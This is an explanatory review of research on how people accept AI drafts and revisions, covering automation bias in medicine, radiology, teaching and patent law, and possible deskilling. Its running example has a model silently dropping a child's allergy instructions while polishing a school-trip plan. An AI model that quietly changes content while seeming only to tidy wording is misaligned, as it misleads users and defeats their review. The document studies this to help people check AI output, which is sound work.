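This comparison is between artifacts and other replies, so it doesn't directly test the effect of polish. An ordinary chat reply can also be polished, and a revised plan could fall into either group. Anthropic suggests that people may question finished-looking work less, but also that they may be doing tasks where facts matter less, or checking the output elsewhere. If a manager prints a revised proposal and reviews it with a pen, the conversation won't show it.

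Observational data like these can show a pattern in people's ordinary work, which Atlassian's experiment cannot, but they can't show that the finished appearance caused it. To test that, a company could randomly show users the same revision as either a formatted document or plain text, and count how many harmful changes each group accepted.

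## Why do people adopt a model's version over their own?

People usually adopt a model's version because they expect it to be better than theirs, and often it is. In experiments, they also adopt it when it is wrong, sometimes even when simple arithmetic would expose the mistake, and using it makes them more confident. Most of these experiments used quiz questions, so applying the results to plans takes some guesswork.

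### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all. Each person answered seven questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants with access to the assistant, a version of ChatGPT, could consult it on each question or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

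The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly in the first and third experiments.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 points when the assistant was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong (the paper gives the fall as 15). People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

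The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. The assistant gave the wrong answer that people already tend to choose, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so many of those who followed it would presumably have given the same answer without it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure, but it averages in questions on which people never consulted the assistant. If the whole fall came from the 53% of questions on which they did, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points.

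People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered their accuracy but didn't clearly make them more likely to follow bad advice. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for people with no limit. When they did reject a wrong answer, though, they were less likely to find the right one themselves. Time pressure may therefore explain less of the problem than busy teachers might think.

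In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Even so, they did much worse when the assistant was wrong than when they had no assistant. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped more, because the same people received both.

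### Surrender or sensible delegation?

Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from the older idea of cognitive offloading. As *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) explains, a person who offloads gives a tool a narrow job, such as arithmetic to a calculator, and stays in charge of the reasoning. A teacher who asks a model to put the times of the school trip into a table is offloading. It becomes surrender if the teacher also lets the model select which allergy instructions to keep and never checks the selection.

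Surrender and offloading are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Shaw and Nave looked at cases where people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. They counted following its advice as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it in favour of the correct answer as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining cases, people rejected the advice but still got the question wrong. However, someone who worked through a question and reached the same wrong answer before consulting the assistant would also count as surrendering.

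A more basic objection is that it is reasonable to follow a source that is usually right. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that surrender "is not inherently irrational". Their participants presumably had no reason to suspect that the assistant was rigged. Even the rigged assistant helped them on balance, since the average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, better than the 46% they would have scored alone.

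The experiments show that people were poor at telling the assistant's good answers from its bad ones on questions that a little arithmetic would have settled, though not that they were foolish to consult it. An author needs the same ability to tell good from bad when a revision contains thirty good changes and two harmful ones.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit ignorance when they can ask an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

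In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The final experiment displayed the AI's advice automatically, and the figures for people with no money at stake were 35% and 1%.

With no money at stake, people with AI answered more questions but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with AI must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. Yet their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

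Other participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. This made them consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still rarely said "I don't know". In the experiment that repeated the payment rule beside every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, compared with 41% for people without AI under the same rule.

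Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. When money was at stake, people with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. Someone who believes that an answer has a 73.5% chance of being right should expect to gain by giving it:

0.735 × 10 − 0.265 × 10 = 4.7 cents

Answering was the right bet given what they believed, and their mistake was being so confident. Film trivia is also hard to check by thinking, unlike the price of a ball. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show what happens when the AI is usually right.

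Admitting ignorance in a plan is often useful. Suppose the teacher's rough version had said "Not sure who has the second injector, ask Mr Osei". A model might tidy this into "Staff will carry both injectors", which removes the reminder to ask and reads as though somebody has already answered the question. If the film results apply here too, the teacher may well stop wondering who has the second injector.

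### Does experience of errors correct trust?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn to distrust a model that keeps making mistakes, but only if somebody tells them the right answers.

In each experiment, psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. In the first two experiments, the advisor was always a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

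When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, 95% switched if the model had always been right before, and 61% switched if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference.

The fifth question in these experiments was one the student had felt unsure about, so switching was easy. A later experiment used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

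| | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be chance. In the top row, feedback protected students from a model with a bad record but seems to have made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. A manager whose last ten proposals came back improved may be similarly vulnerable when the eleventh comes back with a wrong budget.

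In the second experiment, some of the students without feedback rated the model that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the model that was always right, but they followed it just as often. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, describes a similar attitude in one student, who did not trust AI completely but was prepared to consider its suggestion because "it has better knowledge than me".

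Plans rarely provide the kind of feedback that helped. If the teacher adopts "should check packed lunches" and no child brings nuts, the trip goes well and the revision looks fine. When a project fails, the cause could be the plan, the weather or a supplier. Jones and colleagues likewise note that the results of advice in general often come late and depend on many other things.

In the later experiment, 42% of students switched to the assistant's answer after discussing it, but only 17% switched when the assistant stated its answer without discussion. A silent revision also comes without an argument, so it may be less persuasive. But the students could see that the assistant disagreed with them, whereas the teacher first has to find the disagreement.

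### From quiz questions to plans

Most of the quiz participants, unlike someone who has written a plan, had no version of their own to defend. Only Jones and colleagues asked people to commit to an answer before hearing the model's, so of the three studies, theirs is the most like having a plan revised.

The teacher also knows far more about Leila than the students knew about physics. This should help, because in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who were surer of their answers were harder to persuade. But the decision is harder to spot in a revised plan with two pages of improvements than in a quiz, which shows people exactly what they have to decide.

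We can reasonably infer that authors expect a model's changes to be good, follow them readily and don't become much warier without clear evidence of mistakes. The exact percentages don't carry over to plans.

### What workers say about checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at work at least once a week. The workers gave 936 usable examples of their AI use and said they had thought critically in about 59% of them. For each example, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the AI could do the task and that they could do it themselves.

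People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking (coefficient −0.69; *e*^−0.69 ≈ 0.5), which would lower a 60% chance to roughly 43%. Each extra point of self-confidence was associated with about 30% higher odds of critical thinking.

In some of the examples, workers made the same request as the teacher. One who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage more professional said, "I just never thought about it, as critical thinking didn't feel relevant." The worker considered it a simple task that ChatGPT could do easily. That is true of the language, but someone who sees revision as a language task has no reason to check whether the content has changed.

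Others had different reasons. Forty-four people mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota. Fifty-eight said the AI's answers were hard to check, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. One person who wrote marketing campaigns left the checking to another part of the team. But one worker who had asked for help with an email went through all the corrections to learn from them, and said that later emails needed fewer corrections.

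This is evidence about what people remember and are willing to report. Someone who never noticed the need to check may be a poor judge of whether they checked. Causation could also run the other way, since people who seldom check find few mistakes and so have little reason to lose confidence in the AI.

More self-confidence isn't always better. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. It also describes experiments with logic questions from law-school admission tests. In the first, AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4 points, so feeling that the work has gone well is a poor reason to skip checking it.

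### The text in front of the author

Anchoring is the tendency for a starting point to pull later judgements towards it. When an author edits the model's revision instead of her own draft, the model's words become her starting point, and her choices about order and emphasis may remain only in her original draft.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, studied how much editors depart from the text they start with. They analysed 869 keystroke recordings from the experiment by Hazra and colleagues, in which people edited abstracts written by either a model or other researchers. The editors could earn a bonus if reviewers accepted the result, so they had a reason to edit well.

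Before editing, the model's abstracts showed more clearly who did what and had better-built sentences, while the human abstracts were more coherent overall. Editors made an average of about 300 individual edits per abstract, but each abstract largely kept the strengths and weaknesses of its source.

Anchoring would produce this result, but the result doesn't prove anchoring. Nobody wrote an abstract from scratch for comparison, and an editor who thinks a text is good enough has no reason to rewrite it. Da Silva and colleagues also found that weak passages improved most and that editing tended to make strong ones worse. This may not reflect anything particular to editors, since almost any change is likely to improve a very weak passage and worsen a very strong one.

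Knowing that a model wrote a text may not be enough to stop people from adopting its decisions. Among editors with at least a master's degree, those who knew that a model had written the abstract devoted a share of their edits to restructuring that was 16 percentage points lower than among those who didn't know, and a share to word replacement that was 19 points higher. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to the stigma of AI text. Whatever the cause, a teacher who edits this way would replace the phrases that sound like AI and leave the model's decisions about content alone.

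The starting text also affects which questions occur to the reader. When the teacher reads "Staff should check packed lunches", the word "should" may clash with what they know about Leila. But nothing in the text reminds them of the missing line about Mr Osei, so to notice that it has gone, they must remember it themselves and then look for it.

A teacher who reads only the revision, however carefully, can check only the lines that are still there. To find the missing ones, the teacher would have to look for each line of the old plan in the new one, which is slow and dull. The model's new sentence, "Emergency medication will be available throughout the visit", makes the omission harder to notice because it is about the same subject as the missing line. A teacher who vaguely remembers writing something about injectors may mistake the new sentence for that line.

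Having written the original plan may not help someone notice that a line is missing. The teacher remembers deciding that Mr Osei would carry the second injector, and may consider it settled. None of the experiments in this section deleted a line from someone's own plan to test this. Skitka's flight simulator experiment is a partial parallel. Students followed the aid's bad advice more often than they missed events it failed to announce, so missing items aren't always the bigger problem.

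### Whose text is it?

There is little direct evidence on whether writers notice when a revision changes their position. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment on money and happiness, heavy AI users knew that their essays were less in their own voice but didn't seem to mind, so writers can evidently notice a change without objecting to it.

Writing with a model may also change the writer's opinions. Hazra and colleagues cite earlier research in which biased models influenced the opinions of the people who wrote with them. An author whose opinion has moved towards the revision is less likely to object to it.

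In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues studied whether people feel that AI-written text is theirs. Thirty people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York in four ways. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of a GPT-3 draft, chose one of three drafts, and accepted a single draft unchanged. They then uploaded the postcards to a website and filled in the author's name.

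The more influence people had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs. They generally didn't consider themselves the owners of text the AI had written, but they often left the AI out when they named the author. A second study with 96 people found the same mismatch.

Draxler's participants seem to have known quite well that the text wasn't theirs, but they signed it anyway. This doesn't fit easily with one part of Shaw and Nave's theory, that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own. However, postcards about an imaginary holiday are a weak test, because mistakes in them harm nobody.

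A revised plan probably feels more like the author's own than any of those postcards, because she wrote the original. But this feeling comes from having shaped the text, and she can have it without reading the final version closely. A manager may then defend a deadline in "her" proposal that the model added.

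## How often do professionals let faulty AI drafts through?

When researchers tested doctors with AI-drafted messages to patients, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. At work, clinicians often ignore or rewrite such drafts, so a much smaller share of the errors probably reaches patients. However, hospital records don't show which drafts were wrong. Nearly all the evidence is also about text or advice that a model produced from scratch, rather than revisions of a professional's own work.

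### Errors in messages to patients

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each answered 18 patient messages by reviewing and editing replies drafted by an AI. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two overlooked emergencies. One missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

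In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one physician corrected them all. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

Together, these figures mean that at least another 20% edited a faulty draft but left the error in. A physician might have added a kinder opening to the reply about the sick child and still sent the wrong advice. Edits to a document therefore don't show that anyone checked its substance.

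Afterwards, 95% of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. At least four physicians therefore agreed that the drafts were trustworthy but not that they were accurate.

If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. Even the low end of that range means that far from all doctors catch such errors, but the sample is too small to show which kinds of error are hardest to catch. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply.

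### Experience and training

The best-known experiment on experts predates these AI-drafted messages. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category rather than a draft text. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

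The table shows the percentage of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society. They resisted wrong suggestions far better than the beginners, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one.

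These figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists go wrong in practice. As Sánchez points out, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and the readings had no consequences for any patient. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram they rated, so the drop from 82.3% to 45.5% reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and any help from correct ones.

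*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI marks showing possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the correct "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 readings both times. Atlassian's experiment with a flawed proposal also gave weak evidence that experience protects reviewers, but nine readers are too few to show that experienced reviewers are immune to AI errors.

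Experts can also miss what an AI fails to mention. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

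Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points.

The trial had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez notes, so it doesn't show that the course was useless. It also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may have arisen because good recommendations helped one group on three cases where the other group didn't have them, rather than because bad recommendations misled anyone.

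People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about as much under either label. A colleague's revision of a plan might therefore need the same checks as a model's.

### Drafts that clinicians ignore

Clinicians at work are much less willing to use AI text than the simulation might suggest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 staff at a large New York health system over ten months. The software drafted a reply to each patient message, and staff could start from the draft or write their own. They started from the draft in only 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Usage rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the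 instructions given to the AI.

Staff may ignore a draft for several reasons besides finding an error in it. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the researchers suggest that reading so much AI text, much of it irrelevant, was itself a burden. Staff were more likely to use drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians preferred a neutral tone, while support staff were more receptive to a warm one.

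Usage looks much higher in a Dutch study by Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. Over 16 weeks, 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies and started from the AI draft in 58% of them. But only 227 replies, about 25% of the total, passed the researchers' threshold of a 10% match with the draft's wording. In those replies, clinicians typically kept 86% of the draft's words.

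The draft probably influenced more than 25% of the replies, though fewer than the headline figure of 58%. By a second measure of overlap, even the replies below the threshold typically contained 58% of the draft's words, compared with 16% for replies that clinicians wrote from a blank page.

In one exchange the researchers published, a patient who had recently had norovirus was due to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician changed this to four weeks and added that further tests might follow if the result was high. A careful review should look like this, but changing one number barely affects a count of matching words.

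Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds to start their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. They presumably spent the extra time reading the draft. They then wrote faster, so the total time was almost the same (153 seconds versus 157).

Usage also depended heavily on specialty. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%. The researchers had told the model not to give medical advice, so some clinicians may have ignored drafts because they didn't answer the patient's question.

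*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilots used few AI drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used before sending them. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can give physicians more editing to do.

### Notes with no trace of the AI

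Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied students' proposals, looked for AI influence in what doctors wrote after a consultation. Their trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Some patients first talked to a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and sent the specialist a report listing possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only their age and sex.

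If specialists were copying the AI's conclusions, their notes should have differed between the groups. The researchers trained software to tell the groups' notes apart, using 876 of them, and it did no better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments the specialists recorded. They call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content.

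That seems too strong. The researchers showed specialists the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying, and specialists read it for about 15 seconds on average. A professional who receives a revised plan as an editable document could adopt it with one click. When the researchers compared the specialists' notes with the AI's reports, the relevant part of the note was also blank in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

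The AI's influence is hard to detect when the doctor would have reached the same conclusion anyway. The reports explicitly contradicted the notes in fewer than 6% of cases. If a few specialists had adopted a wrong diagnosis, a comparison of whole sets of notes could easily have missed it. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features, so the reports probably influenced some decisions.

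Physicians can also make too little use of a model. Sánchez reviews a trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little, but their scores are evidence against the idea that professionals adopt whatever a model suggests.

### Differences between teachers

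*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 pieces of AI-drafted feedback on students' short answers. The 117 teachers could accept, edit or rewrite the drafts before students saw them, and they accepted 77.8% unchanged.

Teachers differed widely from the average. Fifty-seven never edited anything, while the most active tenth changed about two thirds of their drafts or more. However, some of the 57 may have had little chance to edit. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts each on average, but the number varied enormously, and a teacher who saw only three drafts, all good, and accepted them would count as never editing.

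Teachers mostly shortened the drafts they edited, which averaged 48 words before editing and 41 afterwards. Some edits also changed the content. One teacher replaced congratulations on a correct answer with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer". Another kept the verdict that an answer was correct but added a warning about plagiarism, a suspicion the model had no information about.

A high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily show over-reliance here, because teachers had already made the most important judgement. They had marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the model used those marks to write the feedback. Nobody counted how many of the unchanged drafts contained mistakes. Borchers and colleagues warn that teachers may accept a draft because they are short of time, not because they agree with it.

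### Why experiments and workplace records differ

Most of the experiments measure how people respond to known errors. The workplace records measure how many drafts people used, whether or not the drafts were wrong. A simple formula connects the two:

errors sent = drafts × share used × share of used drafts with an error × share of those errors missed

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts for a clinic, and 50 contain one serious error each. If doctors use every draft and miss two thirds of the errors, about 33 errors reach patients. If they instead use 200 drafts and tend to avoid the bad ones, so that only four contain an error, about three errors reach patients at the same miss rate. Even if doctors were as poor at spotting errors at work as in the simulation, such limited use would still protect most patients.

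The errors in those four drafts probably aren't typical. A doctor can easily discard a draft with an obvious mistake, so the remaining errors will tend to be less obvious. Doctors may miss more than two thirds of them.

Experiments also include more AI errors than usual, because researchers would otherwise need far more participants. The share was 4 in 18 for Biro's physicians, 12 in 40 for the radiologists after their practice set, and 3 in 6 for the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice. A high error rate increases the number of mistakes people make, but it doesn't necessarily make each error harder to catch. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, people may be even more likely to miss a given error from a tool that is nearly always right.

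The lower stakes of an experiment probably have the opposite effect, because a doctor should check more carefully when a real child might be seriously ill. Doctors may also know things about a real patient that an invented case leaves out. A family doctor might remember from last week's visit how much weight the child had lost and realise at once that the draft was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of model advice to physicians have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. Experiments with invented cases may therefore underestimate how many errors professionals notice at work.

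People also differ in how free they are to ignore a draft. The New York staff received drafts they hadn't requested and could easily write a short reply themselves. The teachers on the feedback platform pressed a button to get a draft. Someone who asks a model to revise a plan has also requested the text and intends to use it. I therefore expect acceptance of revised plans to be closer to the teachers' 78% than to New York's 19%, though the tasks differ so much that this is only a guess.

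### Changes to a professional's own judgement

Almost none of these professionals were reviewing changes to their own writing. The students who reviewed suggestions for their own proposals are still the closest comparison.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered questions about cases of rare blood diseases before seeing a model's output and again afterwards. When the output was biased, their second answers were often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. But an unchanged answer could mean that the physician sensibly ignored bad advice. The estimated odds ratio was also 46 with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868, so we can infer almost nothing about the size of the effect.

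A simulation with trainee radiologists is more informative about plans, although the trainees didn't write the plans themselves. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, they classified breast images and chose how to manage the patient's care while seeing a model's estimate of the risk. When the estimate was wrong, they chose the wrong management in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. They combined a wrong classification with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

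The trainees could therefore understand a case and still let the model's estimate influence how they handled it. Similarly, a teacher may know exactly how dangerous nuts are for Leila and still adopt a revision that makes checking the packed lunches optional.

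## Does working from AI output weaken the judgement needed to check it?

It might, but the evidence is thin and the two main studies had conflicting results. After three months of work with an AI tool, experienced patent lawyers were better than their colleagues at correcting a faulty draft unaided, while junior lawyers were on average no better. In a study of colonoscopies, experienced doctors found fewer growths without AI after they had got used to having it than they had before. Neither study followed people who regularly ask a model to revise their plans.

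Deskilling is the loss of an ability, usually through lack of practice. A teacher who has planned school trips for twenty years could lose her ability to spot a missing instruction in this way. A new teacher who has never planned a trip without AI faces a different risk, missed learning, because he may never develop that ability.

### Three months of patent drafting

A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. They randomly chose 90 of the lawyers to receive an AI writing tool, and the other 43 worked without it.

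In *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the experiment, Park (2026) reports that the tool could rewrite a selected sentence, insert new text, look for inconsistencies and comment on a draft as an editor or expert might. It therefore did some revision as well as drafting.

After about 10 days, and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from notes and drawings of an invented product. Only the AI group could use the tool. Lawyers from another firm marked the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The AI group scored 0.34 standard deviations higher the first time, which would move a lawyer up about 10 places in a ranking of 100, and 0.38 higher the second time. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) gained more than senior ones.

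The final test measured the lawyers' judgement without AI help. Each lawyer received a fictional patent application, written by AI and full of errors of substance and style. They corrected five parts of it, including the claims, and wrote five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses.

Patent lawyers do this sort of review for each other, looking for "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that can narrow a patent unnecessarily. But "must" was necessary in the school-trip plan, so a reviewer has to know the field to tell which words are dangerous.

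Senior lawyers who had used the tool for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on this test than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that both high and low scores were more common among juniors who had used AI than among those who hadn't.

In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He thinks only people who already understood the work could use AI to improve their underlying skills.

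The juniors with AI may still have learned during the three months, despite showing no average gain. The juniors without AI spent that time doing ordinary patent work, which presumably taught them something, and the two groups did about equally well on the test. On average, the result shows neither deskilling nor missed learning.

The test may also have suited the seniors, whose normal work includes this kind of review. Juniors might have become better at drafting without AI, but the experiment did not test this.

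### What drop-out does to the result

Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the final test.

| Group | At the start | First draft | Second draft | Review without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI tool | 90 | 70 | 67 | 62 |
| No AI tool | 43 | 35 | 31 | 29 |

Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start of a study, but they can become different if people drop out. For example, if juniors who disliked the tool dropped out, those left in the AI group would be unusually keen on it.

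The drop-out figures are fairly reassuring. About a third of each group dropped out, so the tool doesn't seem to have driven people away. Up to 28 of the 42 lawyers missing from the final test may have left before the first draft, too early for three months of AI use to be the reason. But different kinds of people may have left each group, even at similar rates.

The small number of juniors is a bigger problem. Only 24 took the final test, 17 with AI and 7 without. If scores within each group vary by about one standard deviation, the margin of error for the difference between them is:

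1.96 × √(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.88 standard deviations

The juniors could therefore have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained without the experiment detecting it. For the 67 seniors, the same calculation gives a margin of 0.51, slightly more than their gain of 0.45. Allowing for differences between firms could shrink both margins, but the contrast between seniors and juniors would remain uncertain. The wider spread of junior scores is also unreliable, because seven people are too few to estimate well how much scores normally vary.

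*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the experiment's public registration, describes critique tasks that lawyers would do twice, three months apart. In practice, they did the review without AI only at the end, so there was no earlier test to compare it with. The experiment can compare lawyers with and without the tool, but it can't show whether any lawyer's judgement improved or declined.

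Lichtenberg reports that Google paid for the experiment, built the tool and employed six of the seven authors. That calls for some caution about the drafting gains, but less about the junior result, which does little to promote the tool. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that three months is too short to show what happens over a career.

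### Colonoscopies without the AI

The 2025 colonoscopy study is more direct evidence of deskilling, but its design is weaker. According to Scientific American, the doctors were specialists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They received an AI system that examined the images in real time and flagged adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The system was available on some days but not others.

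In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. The comparison covers 1,443 patients, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*. (Rogelberg gives 28.4% as the rate with AI, but it is the rate before the doctors had any.)

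With that many patients, chance is unlikely to explain the drop if the two periods had similar numbers of patients. But the study was observational, and it compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to work with or without AI. The detection rate could have fallen without any doctor becoming less skilled if the patients in the second period were younger or healthier, or if the doctors were busier. It could also have fallen if clinics tended to use the AI for higher-risk patients, because the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

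Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, suspects that doctors had become used to looking for the green box that the system drew around a possible growth. He calls this the "Google Maps effect". His team hadn't expected the fall and collected no data on its cause.

Even if he is right, the doctors may not have lost a skill in the usual sense. They may have developed a habit of waiting for the box, which might fade after a week without it, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the system for several months and seeing whether detection recovers.

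Oddly, experience seems to have helped the lawyers but not these doctors. It also helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, and perhaps helped Atlassian's reviewers see past polish, but both groups had the AI's work in front of them. One possible reason for the difference between the lawyers and the doctors is that the green box showed the doctors where to look, while the lawyers had to decide what to do with the tool's text. If so, a tool that highlights the weak lines in a plan could make its users worse at checking the lines it doesn't highlight.

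### Finishing more and understanding less

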